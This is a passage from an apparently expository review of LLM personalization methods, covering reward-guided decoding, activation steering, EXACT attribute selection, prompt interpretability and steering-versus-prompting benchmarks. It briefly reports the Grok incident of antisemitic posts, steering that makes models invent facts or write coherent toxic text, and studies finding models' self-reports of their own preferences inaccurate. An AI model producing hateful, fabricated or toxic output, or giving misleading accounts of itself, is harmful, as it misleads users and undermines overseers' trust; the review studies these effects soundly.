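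$$\log \pi(\text{token}) + \beta\, w \cdot \phi(\text{token})$$

Because the reward model is separate, it also worked with four other main models without further training. PAD can handle preferences it was not trained on, such as "expert" or "creative". However, generation took two to three times as long and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

Chen and colleagues also tested a prompt that simply states the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each method's answers over the unmodified model's, averaged over helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

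| Requests | Preferences applied | PAD | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | one at a time | 84% | 78% |
| P-Soups | all three together | 78% | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | one at a time | 80% | 75% |
| HelpSteer2 | all three together | 69% | 60% |

So the prompt gave much of the benefit without a second model, except on humour, which a reward model scored separately. On the P-Soups requests, the prompt raised the humour score only from −0.93 to −0.79, while PAD raised it to 1.50. The main model had been fine-tuned on instructions but not on people's preferences, so a chat model trained on both might have followed the prompt better.

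### Learning the attributes too

Drift's weights can only be as good as its list of attributes. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, avoid writing a list by learning a few underlying qualities from many users' choices. They model user u's reward as a weighted sum of J learned scores, which all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

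A new user then only needs a set of weights λ. The software asks the user to choose between two responses, selecting the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, and updates the weights after each choice. Fifteen choices between pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 between random pairs. The learned qualities have no names, but GPT-4 labelled some of these qualities after examining high- and low-scoring responses, for example as "Informal vs. Formal".

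This is one of the few methods that real people have tested on answers generated for them. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 choices, which the software used to learn their weights. Each volunteer then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's default ones. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Some of this gain may come from qualities that most people like rather than from each person's own weights.

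Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the method with system prompts that PRISM participants had written for themselves. Answers generated with those prompts beat unpersonalised answers in 61.9% of comparisons, while answers generated with the learned weights did so in 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, a language model imitating the participants judged the answers, and the participants themselves might have valued their own prompts more.

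### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering changes the model's computation before it produces any logits. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the technique, cites the Plug-and-Play Language Model as a precursor.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 style traits, including formal tone and short, punchy sentences. For each trait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to show it and instructions to avoid it, together with neutral questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model removed answers that failed to follow them. The software then averaged the activations at one layer l over all the tokens of the remaining answers. The vector for trait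 k is the average with the trait minus the average without it:

$$v_k = \bar{h}_{\text{with } k} - \bar{h}_{\text{without } k}$$

When the model later answers a user, the software changes the activation $h_t$ at each token to

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha v_k$$

The number α sets the strength of the trait. As Lambert explains, a negative α suppresses the trait, so a developer can use a vector for what a user dislikes as well as what they want. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues therefore searched for the layer and strength that expressed each trait most clearly while keeping a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. Vectors can be added together, so a developer could in principle give Ruth 0.8 of the concise vector and 0.6 of the formal one, though each trait tends to be weaker when combined.

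The strengths can also adapt to one user. The system in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) stores a direction and a strength for each of five preference dimensions and increases the strength when the user rejects or ignores a suggestion.

Other methods derive vectors from a user's history instead of named traits. *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice on the same past request and response, once with context relevant to the user and once with irrelevant context, and stores the difference in activations. For a new request, it retrieves and combines the differences from the most similar past requests. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) combines a vector for stable writing habits with others for habits that depend on context.

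Subbiah and colleagues' procedure still requires someone to describe the trait and a model to turn that description into instructions. A poorly worded instruction would produce a poor vector, although the wording no longer takes up space in Ruth's prompt.

### Choosing words for the prompt

EXACT, the method that Yu and colleagues propose as an alternative to curated prompts, leaves both logits and activations alone. It uses Ruth's choices to select a few words and puts them in her prompt:

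1. Take one of her preference pairs and try adding each of the 42 attributes to the request. Keep the one that most favours the response she preferred.
2. With that attribute in place, try the remaining 41 and keep the best. Then try the remaining 40.
3. Store the three attributes with the request. If the same request appears in several pairs, keep only the set with the highest score.
4. When Ruth makes a new request, convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the most similar past request.
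5. Add a line with the stored attributes after the new request, such as "Attributes: Formal, Concise, Direct", and generate the answer.

The score of a set of attributes A is the gap

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x, A) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, A)$$

Steps 1 and 2 test 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 candidate sets per pair, instead of all 11,480 possible sets of three. Both steps run in advance, so Ruth waits only for the last two steps. Retrieval accounted for 5.27% of the response time. Unlike Drift, EXACT needs only one language model to generate answers, though it also uses a small model for the embeddings.

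Adding the best attribute at each step is called a greedy search. It can miss attributes that help only in combination, so Yu and colleagues apply a known theorem to limit the loss. Let F be the average improvement in the gap over the prompt without attributes, $S_k$ the greedy set of k attributes and $S^*$ the best possible set of that size. Then

$$F(S_k) \ge (1 - e^{-\gamma})\, F(S^*)$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much more attributes can help together than separately. If they never help more together, γ is 1 and the greedy set reaches at least 63% of the best score. If the separate gains can add up to as little as half the joint gain, γ is 0.5 and the guarantee falls to 39%.

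Yu and colleagues assume that γ is positive but don't estimate it. Their theorem also assumes that adding an attribute never lowers the score, which seems doubtful for a list that contains both Formal and Internet Slang. Yu and colleagues suggest adding an attribute only if it raises the score. This rule keeps the greedy search from lowering the score, but the proof also requires that adding the greedy choices to the best set doesn't lower that set's score, and the rule can't ensure that.

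Their direct check is more convincing. On the summary data, the greedy sets of three reached 91% to 97% of the best possible score, depending on the model. So the search works well, but a high score only means that three words separate a past pair, not that they describe Ruth's taste. With 11,480 possible sets and only one pair to explain, the winning set may partly reflect accidents in the two responses' wording.

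### Do preferences shift with the topic?

EXACT stores a separate set of attributes for each request because Yu and colleagues think one profile can't describe a person. They cite Slovic's argument that people construct preferences in context instead of looking them up. In a classic example from his research, people choose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they rejected.

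That example concerns how researchers ask the question, whereas EXACT adapts to the topic of a request. Slovic's argument also raises a problem for every method that learns from pairs of responses. If people construct a preference while comparing two responses, it may not match what they want when reading a single answer.

Suppose Ruth wants a formality of 0.9 in letters and 0.1 in gardening advice. A profile that averages them gives 0.5, which suits neither, and more data won't correct it. Yu and colleagues assume that a user's requests form well-separated topics in the embedding space. They prove that an overall average stays wrong for some topics, while retrieval finds the right topic with high probability, given enough past requests on each.

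But the theorem is about the embeddings of requests, not attributes. It shows that software can recognise a gardening question, without showing whether Ruth wants something different from gardening answers than from answers on other topics. The theorem's retrieval method also averages many requests per topic, while EXACT uses only the nearest one.

Yu and colleagues give examples of users whose preferences seem to shift. One user preferred a structured recipe for lasagne, with ingredients and numbered steps, but flowing prose to numbered tips on last-minute cramming. However, the rejected lasagne answer said only that there are many great recipes and that it depends on personal preference. Anyone who wanted to cook would have picked the recipe, so the choice reveals little about a taste for structure. (The paper also seems to have swapped the names of its two datasets in these examples.)

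In another case, retrieval for ten test requests from one user used only two of that user's past requests, one six times and the other four times. Their attribute sets were (Formal, Concise, Principled) and (Concise, Emotion, Base). Yu and colleagues see the difference as evidence of shifting preferences, but sets each fitted to a single pair would probably differ even if the user's taste never changed.

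A comparison without retrieval gives better support. Using one attribute set for all of a user's requests lowered accuracy on the summary data from 65.12% to 57.43% with Llama, and by similar amounts with the other models. This single set scored highest on the past data. If it was chosen for the highest score on any one pair, rather than the best average over all pairs, it was a weak alternative.

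*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticises personalised reward models that reduce scenario-dependent preferences to a small, fixed set of principles. EXACT can vary which attributes it selects, but only from a fixed vocabulary.

### How well does EXACT predict choices?

The main test used PRISM and a collection of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. Yu and colleagues gave each method 80% of a user's pairs and checked whether it ranked the preferred response higher in each of the remaining pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

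| Data | Model | History injection | Drift | Reward model per user | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.22 | 58.96 | 54.78 | 66.62 |
| PRISM | Gemma 2 9B | 59.27 | 61.31 | 58.91 | 65.93 |
| PRISM | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.83 | 56.16 | 49.58 | 66.41 |
| Summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.54 | 58.68 | 54.21 | 65.12 |
| Summaries | Gemma 2 9B | 63.58 | 58.21 | 54.33 | 66.01 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.04 | 55.63 | 60.75 | 60.28 |

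EXACT did best in five of the six rows, and a reward model trained for each user did slightly better in the other. EXACT still got about a third of the choices wrong. Giving it five attributes instead of three helped a little on some models, and ten rarely helped further. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the prompt doesn't show which attributes matter most.

The samples are small. Each run drew ten users, and a PRISM user has about 20 pairs, which leaves about four for testing. That makes about 40 test pairs per run and 120 over the three runs, so EXACT's 9.4-point lead over history injection with Llama amounts to about 11 pairs. Chance alone should make accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of about seven points. The paper reports about one point or less for every method, and its description of the experiment doesn't explain why.

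The small histories also put Drift at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues designed it for 50 to 100 pairs per user and it had only about 16 for each PRISM user.

It's also unclear what some of the figures measure. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues count a pair as correct if the attributes increase the gap in favour of the preferred response, even if the model still ranks the rejected one higher. Yet the appendix's results for Llama and Gemma are identical to those in the main test. For Qwen, the appendix gives EXACT a score of 60.75%, which is the reward model's score in the main test, where EXACT scored 60.28%.

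Gemini 3 Flash evaluated the generated text by reading a user's past choices and judging which of two new answers fitted them better. EXACT's answers beat the unmodified model's 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for Drift and 64% to 71% for the reward model. The test covered only the summary data, with 15 requests from each of ten users. With 150 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so only EXACT's lead with Gemma, at 78% against 66% and 67%, looks clear. The users did not judge the new answers.

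### What are the attributes?

The examples in the EXACT paper don't match its published list of 42 attributes. Six examples show the attributes selected for a request. They use 14 different words, ten of which, including Enthusiastic, Practical, Faithful and Clear, aren't on the list. Only one of the six could have come from the method as described. The examples may be invented or date from an earlier version of the list, but readers can't use them to judge what EXACT selects.

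The list also includes Base, which in Drift is the name of the neutral prompt. EXACT treats it as an attribute, so the user whose set was Concise, Emotion and Base would have had the word "Base" added to some requests. It's hard to predict how that would affect a model's output.

EXACT makes the choice of words less arbitrary because it uses a score based on past choices instead of a developer's hunch. But it still steers the model through the wording of the prompt, and nobody tested whether "Concise" works better than "Brief", or whether "Attributes:" is a good way to introduce the list.

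Yu and colleagues tested only one ordinary prompting method, history injection, which pastes up to 200 past choices into the prompt and cuts them off at 20,000 characters. They didn't test a carefully written instruction, or a short description that a model writes after reading the user's choices, as in CIPHER and PREDICT. Either could specify that Ruth wants two formal sentences about ferns but a warmer letter to a friend, which no three words from the list can convey.

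## Is a list of attributes easier to interpret than a prompt?

Yu and colleagues call the words that EXACT selects a transparent and interpretable description of a user. They measured how well the words predict choices and improve answers, but did not test whether reading the words helps anyone understand the user or the model better.

A stored preference can be interpretable in at least three ways. Ruth may be able to read it and correct it. She may be able to predict from its wording what the model will do. A developer may be able to trace odd behavior to one line or one attribute. A prompt or a list can be interpretable in one of these ways but not the others.

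### Can a person read and correct the preference?

A prompt such as "Answer briefly and in a formal tone" is easy to read. Researchers who work on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, see this as a major advantage of plain language, because such systems usually represent a user as a row of numbers that nobody can read. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes replacing the numbers with a profile short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. Software would write the profile from the user's ratings or past behaviour, then recommend items from the profile alone, because if the system also uses a hidden history, editing the profile may change nothing.

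Automatically written profiles have gaps. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) generated profiles from people's reviews, and these profiles missed preferences that the reviews seldom mentioned. The average rating was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of profiles listed only likes. A user who notices a missing dislike can add it, but this helps only if the system acts on the change.

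In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing a written profile changes film rankings as requested. They had Llama 3.1 8B write profiles of users' film preferences and then edited them, for example by adding that the user does not want films in which the dog dies. For each edit, they measured the chance that a film with the named content ranked above a film without it. Across 94 genres and content warnings, asking for more of something raised this chance by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. Most edits changed the rankings in the requested direction, but the request about the dog lowered the chance by only 0.1 points.

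The model seems to have interpreted the edits correctly but lacked information about the films. When Zhou and colleagues added a note to each film on whether it had the sensitive content, requests to avoid that content lowered the chance by 17.2 points instead of 1.7. In another version of the system, which ranked films by how similar their embeddings were to the profile's, the requests for less raised the chance by 4.7 points. Apparently any mention of a topic, even as a dislike, makes a profile more similar to films about it. Users could understand these profiles and still be wrong about what the system would do.

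Users may also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted AI help, but it had almost no relation to their choices. Effort had the strongest influence, with a correlation of 0.60. People ranked it only slightly below urgency (an average rank of 2.18, against 2.06), so their self-knowledge was poor, but they did recognize that effort mattered.

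Three attribute words take less time to read than a paragraph. However, EXACT stores a separate set for each past request, so Ruth might have to check dozens of sets. She would also struggle to correct "Principled" or "Base" without knowing how either word affects her answers. With history injection, she could read all her past choices in the prompt and still not find the preference stated.

### Does the wording of a prompt predict the answer?

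*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) is the best-known evidence against assuming that models interpret prompts as written. The study had older models judge whether one sentence follows from another, using more than 30 templates. Some templates described this task properly. Misleading templates asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, and irrelevant ones inserted a sentence about boiling bonito flakes. After seeing a few worked examples, the models did as well with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. Results with the misleading templates were mixed, and every model did worse with at least some of them.

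The worked examples probably taught the models the task, so the template added little. Without examples, only the models trained to follow instructions did much better than guessing. A small model of this kind did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones. T0++, which was trained on the widest range of datasets, performed differently with each type of template, though it still did surprisingly well with the bad ones.

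An effective prompt doesn't have to consist of words. Webson and Pavlick describe "continuous prompts", in which training adjusts the numbers that represent a few extra tokens until the model does the task well. The resulting numbers often match no real word. Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts that produced the target, whether or not a person could make sense of them.

This doesn't mean a sensible prompt is a poor guide to current models, which have had far more training on instructions. Ruth's case also differs because the model has to get the formal tone from her instruction, since nothing in a question about ferns suggests it. Two sentences followed by a yes/no question hint at the task even without an instruction.

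*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. A model chose between two options on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should give a rounded figure or the exact one, and wrote a description of itself. A second model then answered the same questions with this description as its system prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, unrelated models scored about 0.89 without a description, and a model compared with a fresh copy of itself scored 0.979. Self-descriptions of 100 to 2,000 words did not raise the 0.89 score on average.

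Explicit policies worked much better. Babu and colleagues wrote three, each about 150 words long, that set out preferences without mentioning any of the test questions. When one model was following a policy, putting the same text in a second model's prompt raised the similarity between them by 0.198. Giving the second model a self-description that the first wrote while following the policy raised it by 0.185. These policies were further from the models' normal behaviour, so similarity had more room to increase. Still, the result shows that current models can apply a general written preference to questions it doesn't mention.

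The ordinary self-descriptions did affect behaviour, but in most pairs they unexpectedly made the second model less like the author. Even the author's similarity to its own earlier choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918 after it read its description, slightly more than it fell after unrelated prose of about the same length. Ruth therefore has more reason to trust a prompt that gives a rule, such as "use at most two sentences", than one that describes her as a practical person who values clarity.

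If the wording doesn't predict an effect, a developer can measure it, but the measurement may apply only to one model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether the effects of 57 persona attributes carry over to new questions, reworded prompts and other models. The effects were "predictable without being portable", a phrase that Babu and colleagues quote. Relationships fitted on one pair of small open models often predicted a second pair's behaviour no better than a simple scaling fitted only to the second pair.

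### What does a label mean to the model?

"Principled" could mean honest, strict about rules or inclined to moralise. Ruth knows which she would mean, but the word's effect depends on what the model learned to associate with it.

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, developed a way to find words whose effect on a model differs from what people expect. For each word, they took text the model had written in response to it and calculated which change to the model's internal representation of a neutral prompt would make that text more likely. Words that call for similar changes have similar effects on the model. They then looked for pairs of words that had similar effects but that three human annotators agreed should not go together.

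Asking a model for one attribute can also change others. When Llama 3 8B wrote enthusiastic pieces, GPT-4 judged them more dishonest than the ordinary versions 97% of the time. One of them hailed water vapour on Mars as a possible sign of life. Asking for humour made the text more inaccurate in every comparison, and asking Mistral 7B for wit made its text more disrespectful in 98%.

GPT-4 only compared texts in pairs, so "more dishonest" may mean only slightly exaggerated, and both models are small and now old. But the method did find real side effects. In this kind of writing task, the unexpected effects it flagged for Llama 3 appeared in 80% of comparisons on average. For unexpected pairs chosen without reference to the model, the figure was 48%, about chance level.

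The words in these tests were part of ordinary requests, so an instruction to be enthusiastic has the same problem as a label. But Ruth can add "but don't exaggerate" to an instruction, while a fixed list only lets her pick another word. Some words on the list are also hard to interpret in context. For example, EXACT selected Principled for a user who was judging summaries of Reddit posts, and it isn't clear what a principled summary would be.

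A fixed list also omits some preferences. EXACT's list of 42 words includes Concise but has no word for detailed answers, headings, warnings or refusals. It has no word for "in numbered steps" either, the format that one user preferred for the lasagne recipe.

Attributes left off a list can matter more than those on it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how important seven attributes, including factuality and creativity, were to them and then rated responses on a scale up to 100. Of the measured text features, length had the strongest association with ratings, though participants had not been asked about it. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, and refusals and disclaimers with lower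 ones.

### Does the label describe the person or the model?

EXACT selects a word based on one model's probabilities for two texts, so it doesn't follow that Ruth is principled. Another model might favour the same response most strongly under "Respect" or "Modest", even though Ruth hasn't changed.

A label can also predict Ruth's choices because it captures something nearly everyone likes. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious possibility in PRISM, one of EXACT's two test sets. Information about a person improved their predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11. The participants did differ consistently, especially in how much they valued length, but a median of six conversations each was too little data to measure those differences well. One way to check Ruth's labels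 would be to try them on another user, because labels that predict his choices equally well aren't specific to her.

It's also unclear what a true description would be. Participants who gave an attribute high priority did not give higher ratings to responses that scored higher on the text measure designed to represent it, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. A word like "informative" therefore seems to refer to an impression readers share rather than to anything software can easily count.

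Concrete requests predicted concrete tastes better than abstract priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this weight. A request from Ruth to "make it shorter" is probably better evidence of her taste in length than a high score for an abstract quality.

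Software could try to recover equally concrete principles from her preference pairs. A language model would read the pairs and propose a rule such as "prefers the shorter reply", and the software would count how many of her other choices the rule predicts correctly. Anyone can check this rule by counting words, so its score doesn't depend on a model's probabilities the way an EXACT label's score does. A proposed rule can also name qualities that nobody put on a list. If two rules fit her choices equally well, she would need to judge new pairs on which the rules disagree.

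Broad summaries of a model's choices performed poorly in *The Quine Test*. Babu and colleagues had one model write a 500-word description of a second model, based on the second model's answers to 90 questions. The description didn't help other models match the second model's choices on 110 separate test questions. The 90 questions were a weak source because models' answers to them often depended on the order of the options. But descriptions that models wrote of themselves, based on their own answers to questions with more stable answers, didn't help on average either.

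### Which part caused the effect?

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed this to a code update that had added outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Although the instructions were in plain English, xAI still had to run ablations (tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes) to find the cause.

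In the statement, which Willison (2025) also quotes, xAI blames three "operative lines". One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which looks risky. The other two look like ordinary style advice. One was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response", and the other was an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

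This is xAI's account of its own failure, and the quoted statement includes no measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether one line would have been enough to cause it. If the account is right, people could read the instructions without foreseeing their effect. Readability did help afterwards, because xAI could remove the code that had added the lines and publish the new system prompt for others to inspect.

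Software can run such removal tests without generating new replies if it has access to the model's probabilities. For a prompt m and a reply y, the contribution of line i is

$$a_i = \log \pi(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi(y \mid x, m_{-i})$$

where $m_{-i}$ is the prompt without that line. A positive value means that the line made this reply more likely. But removing one line at a time can miss effects when lines overlap. Suppose Ruth's prompt contains two instructions about length, with these invented results:

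| Instructions in the prompt | Average reply |
|---|---|
| neither | 120 words |
| "Answer briefly" | 40 words |
| "Use at most two sentences" | 35 words |
| both | 30 words |

Removing "Answer briefly" from the full prompt makes the answer five words longer, and removing "Use at most two sentences" instead makes it ten words longer. The two instructions therefore seem to account for 15 words, although together they cut 90. A standard remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, averages each line's effect over every order in which one could add the lines. It assigns 42.5 words to "Answer briefly" and 47.5 to "Use at most two sentences", which add up to 90. The full calculation needs a result for every combination of lines, and a prompt with 20 lines has more than a million combinations, so in practice software has to sample them.

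Three attribute labels have only eight combinations, which gives a short list an advantage in this kind of test. But labels overlap too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Direct and Concise both encourage brevity, and that Formal often occurs with Respect. If Ruth's answers are too short, deleting Concise may do little while Direct remains. And once EXACT has picked Concise, Direct may add so little that the search picks a different label, so she may care about directness even if Direct is missing from her list.

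Numbers from rating data need the same caution. *HelpSteer* (Wang et al.) reports that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. But correctness alone, which has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, explains 72.7%, so the other three attributes add only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence may still matter to readers, since its own correlation with helpfulness is 0.63. Correct responses were usually coherent too, so coherence adds little to the regression once correctness is included. The unexplained 27% may come from qualities outside the list or from inconsistent ratings.

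Drift allows the most precise attribution because its formula gives each attribute's exact effect on every token. But each word affects the words after it, so these per-token effects don't show how the whole reply would have read without the attribute.

### Can a model report its own weights?

Instead of running removal tests, a developer could ask the model how much weight it gives each attribute. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of such reports in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each customer had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, but the training examples showed only the choices. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations to report those weights.

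The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions of the models without this fine-tuning scored close to zero, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Training the models on correct reports for half of the customers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for new kinds of choices, where the models relied on their existing assumptions about a character's taste, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Even at a correlation of 0.75, the reports account for only about 56% of the variation in the weights.

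*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found that good choices don't guarantee good reports. The table shows correlations for one model at two points in its training, which covered choices but not reports.

| Qwen3 32B | Intended weights and choices | Choices and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.82 | 0.25 |
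| Later version | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The 4B and 8B models also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so a developer who relied on the reports would have done worse than by guessing.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise a reliable report without knowing the right answer. They measured which parts of a small set of added weights mattered when a model made choices and which mattered when it described those choices. In 32 matched pairs of models, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, where 1 is an exact match. The measure requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

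Both studies concern preferences that models learned in training, mostly about products with measurable features. When the preference is in the prompt, a model can repeat the word "briefly" without any insight into its own workings. Neither study tested whether a model can report how much that word shortens Ruth's answers, which is what she would want to know.

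## Which approach gives people more control in direct comparisons?

Ruth could type a sentence, pick labels or move a slider. To learn which gives her more control, researchers have to test them on the same task. Most such studies compare prompts with activation steering, and most use small open models because steering requires access to a model's activations.

### Adding a concept to an answer

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and that instruction went before the request. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on half of the test requests and used the best one on the other half.

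A judge model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer scores 0 if it doesn't contain the concept at all.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
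| Vector learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Vector from average differences (DiffMean) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting did best on both models, with a much larger lead on the 9B model. There, the simple difference vector, the kind Subbiah and colleagues use for writing styles, scored less than a quarter as much as the prompt. But the prompt's score of 1.07 was only about half of the maximum, so prompting was also far from reliable.

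The weakest method in the table relies on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues underrated it by using poorly labelled features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", which brought the method close to LoRA, though still below prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches and dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. Their result therefore applies to concepts that suit the method, which may not include the ones a user wants.

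Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting can seem to have an unfair advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That matters for understanding how models work, but Ruth can just use the advantage. A bigger problem for her is that many of AxBench's concepts are particular words or topics, and making a model mention a bridge is not much like making it write formally.

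### Stronger steering, worse summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested properties closer to Ruth's. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They made each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. For the prompts, they added an instruction to the summary request, such as to use simple language or emphasise optimistic viewpoints.

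With Llama 3 1B, the smallest Llama in the test, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 under a neutral prompt. Other prompts lowered this to −0.30 or raised it to 0.27. A vector at strength 1 had a similar effect, moving it to −0.30 or 0.20. At strength 2, the vector moved it to −0.55 or 0.79, well outside the prompts' range. Prompting was better at making the summaries harder to read, and the two methods were about equally good at making them easier to read.

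Braun and colleagues write in their abstract that prompting gives weaker control, but they found this mainly with the smaller models. On the larger models, the two methods were about equal.

The extra control also came at steering strengths that reduce quality. With Llama 3 8B, summaries stayed close to the reference summaries at sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and got steadily worse outside that range. At high strengths, models first invented facts that suited the requested sentiment and then repeated the same few words. Larger models could take more steering before this happened. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

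Combining a prompt with a steering vector, both at moderate strength, worked best. With Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. The combination also made models write coherent toxic text, which is a drawback for anyone who relies on a model's safety training.

### Several styles at once

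Ruth wants two properties at once, and many people want more than two. Subbiah and colleagues tested their 36 style vectors on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time and in combination. Formal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure were among the ten most effective vectors on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. The vectors seem to work best for styles that models often use anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters only at the end of a line, but its vector is added at every token.

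Many vectors became weaker when the models wrote emails or summaries instead of answering the short questions used to make the vectors. The drop was larger for summaries than for emails, possibly because summaries are usually impersonal. The vectors for headings and second-person narration transferred badly on both models, although the one for tweet style became stronger.

Combining two vectors reduced the expression of each trait by an average of 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the combination method. Expression also traded off against coherence. On Llama, the method that lost the least expression, 16 points, scored 56 out of 100 for coherence, while another method scored 95 but lost 26 points of expression.

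Subbiah and colleagues didn't test prompts, but their email and summary tasks come from an earlier benchmark that did. Each simulated user in that benchmark has about four preferences, and scores run from −2 to 2, as in the tests of PREDICT. In their study, most methods of combining four vectors scored zero or below. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, written descriptions of users' preferences scored above 1 on both tasks. The studies had different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

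### From a general aim to an exact word

"Formal" is a general aim, while "at most two sentences" is a requirement that anyone can check. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested goals at three levels of detail. The first is a general aim, such as sounding enthusiastic. The second specifies the manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the third specifies the exact wording, such as using "hooray". The paper's benchmark, SteerEval, has the same name as an unrelated test of film profiles.

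The benchmark covers language, sentiment and personality, with eight goals at each level in each area. A judge model rated answers from 0 to 4 on how well they met the goal, relevance and fluency, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean. The table averages the published results over the three areas and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B).

| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
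|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Vector from average differences (DiffMean) | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Vector learned from preference pairs (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often gets worse as goals become more specific, but in these averages that happens only with activation steering. Prompts did about as well with exact wording as with general aims, while the simple difference vector did hardly better than no steering. A prompt can quote the required word, but a vector made from average activations mostly captures what many texts have in common.

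For general aims, the two approaches were close. With both vectors in the table, Gemma's answers reflected general aims more strongly than with prompts, but lower relevance and fluency offset most of this lead. A vector might therefore make Ruth's answers formal, but her two-sentence limit would probably work better in the prompt.
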